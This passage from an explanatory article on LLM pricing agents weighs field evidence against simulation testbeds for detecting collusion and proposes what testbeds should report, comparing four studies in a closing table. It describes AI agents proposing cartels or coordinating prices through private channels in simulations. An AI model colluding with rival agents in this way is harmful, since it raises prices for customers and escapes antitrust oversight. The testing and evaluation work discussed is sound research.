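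These data are even less informative about LLM agents. The list of AI skills includes machine learning, speech recognition and chatbots, but not language models. A firm that buys an LLM pricing tool from a supplier might never advertise a job that requires these skills, a limitation that Adams and colleagues acknowledge for bought-in software generally. They explain higher markups with a model in which a monopolist uses AI to learn what customers will pay, so markups can rise without collusion.

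Better evidence may soon be possible because, as Fish and colleagues note, Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu have adopted generative AI pricing tools. Researchers could simulate an airline's tool before it is used on new routes, publish a forecast of fares and compare the forecast with the actual fares. Routes with no competing airline would help researchers distinguish the effects of collusion from those of better knowledge of demand, as petrol stations without local competitors did in Germany.

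### Why testbeds are still worth running

Field evidence can take years to appear. The German software spread in 2017, but the study wasn't published in a journal until 2024, when a new kind of pricing agent was already in use. A testbed can reveal a problem before customers pay the higher prices. It also allows experiments that would be impractical in a real market, such as forced price cuts. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing algorithms in a testbed before they are used and flag any that punish price cuts to keep prices high.

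A testbed can reveal a danger even if it isn't representative. If an agent proposes a cartel in a simulation that closely matches its intended use, the developer knows the instructions and safeguards failed at least once. A clean result is weaker evidence, because a different prompt, rival or model might produce the failure. Authorities should therefore use testbeds to find problems and compare safeguards, but be slow to accept a good score as proof that an agent is safe.

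Firms have their own reason to run these tests. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that a company can't claim to have a serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. Simulation is one of the few ways to learn how an LLM agent responds to rivals, because the agent's rules aren't written in code that a lawyer could read.

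### What to report

Four pieces of information would let readers judge what a testbed can predict:

- The target. Researchers should name the AI system or the group of people they want to forecast. For an AI system, this includes the model version, instructions, display and likely rivals.
- A benchmark. Forecasts about people need human data from the same task. Forecasts about AI agents need a theoretical price for the actual number of sellers, or the outcome when the agents can't coordinate.
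- A treatment-effect test. Before predicting the effect of an untried change, researchers should make a change whose effect they already know, from people if the agents represent people and from the deployed system if they represent that. If no such record exists, they can at least compare the response with theory.
- Variation in prompt and model. Researchers should choose several wordings before seeing any results, test at least two unrelated models and count whole simulations as observations.

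None of the four testbeds meets all of these conditions for its results on collusion or coordination, although each meets some.

| Testbed | Target | Benchmark | Treatments compared | Prompts and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *EconEvals*, collusion test | AI pricing agents in general | Nash and monopoly prices | None | One prompt, seven models |
| Agrawal and colleagues | AI sellers facing AI buyers | $90, one of many competitive prices | Messages, oversight and pressure | Wording varied only as a treatment, two models |
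| LessWrong auctions | AI traders with a private channel | None | Some games without messages between sellers, but no comparison of prices | One main prompt, 13 models |
| *Worse Together* | AI agents that serve different users | A single coordinator and, in some environments, the best possible outcome | Separate agents or one, with and without messages | Several sets of instructions, up to five models |
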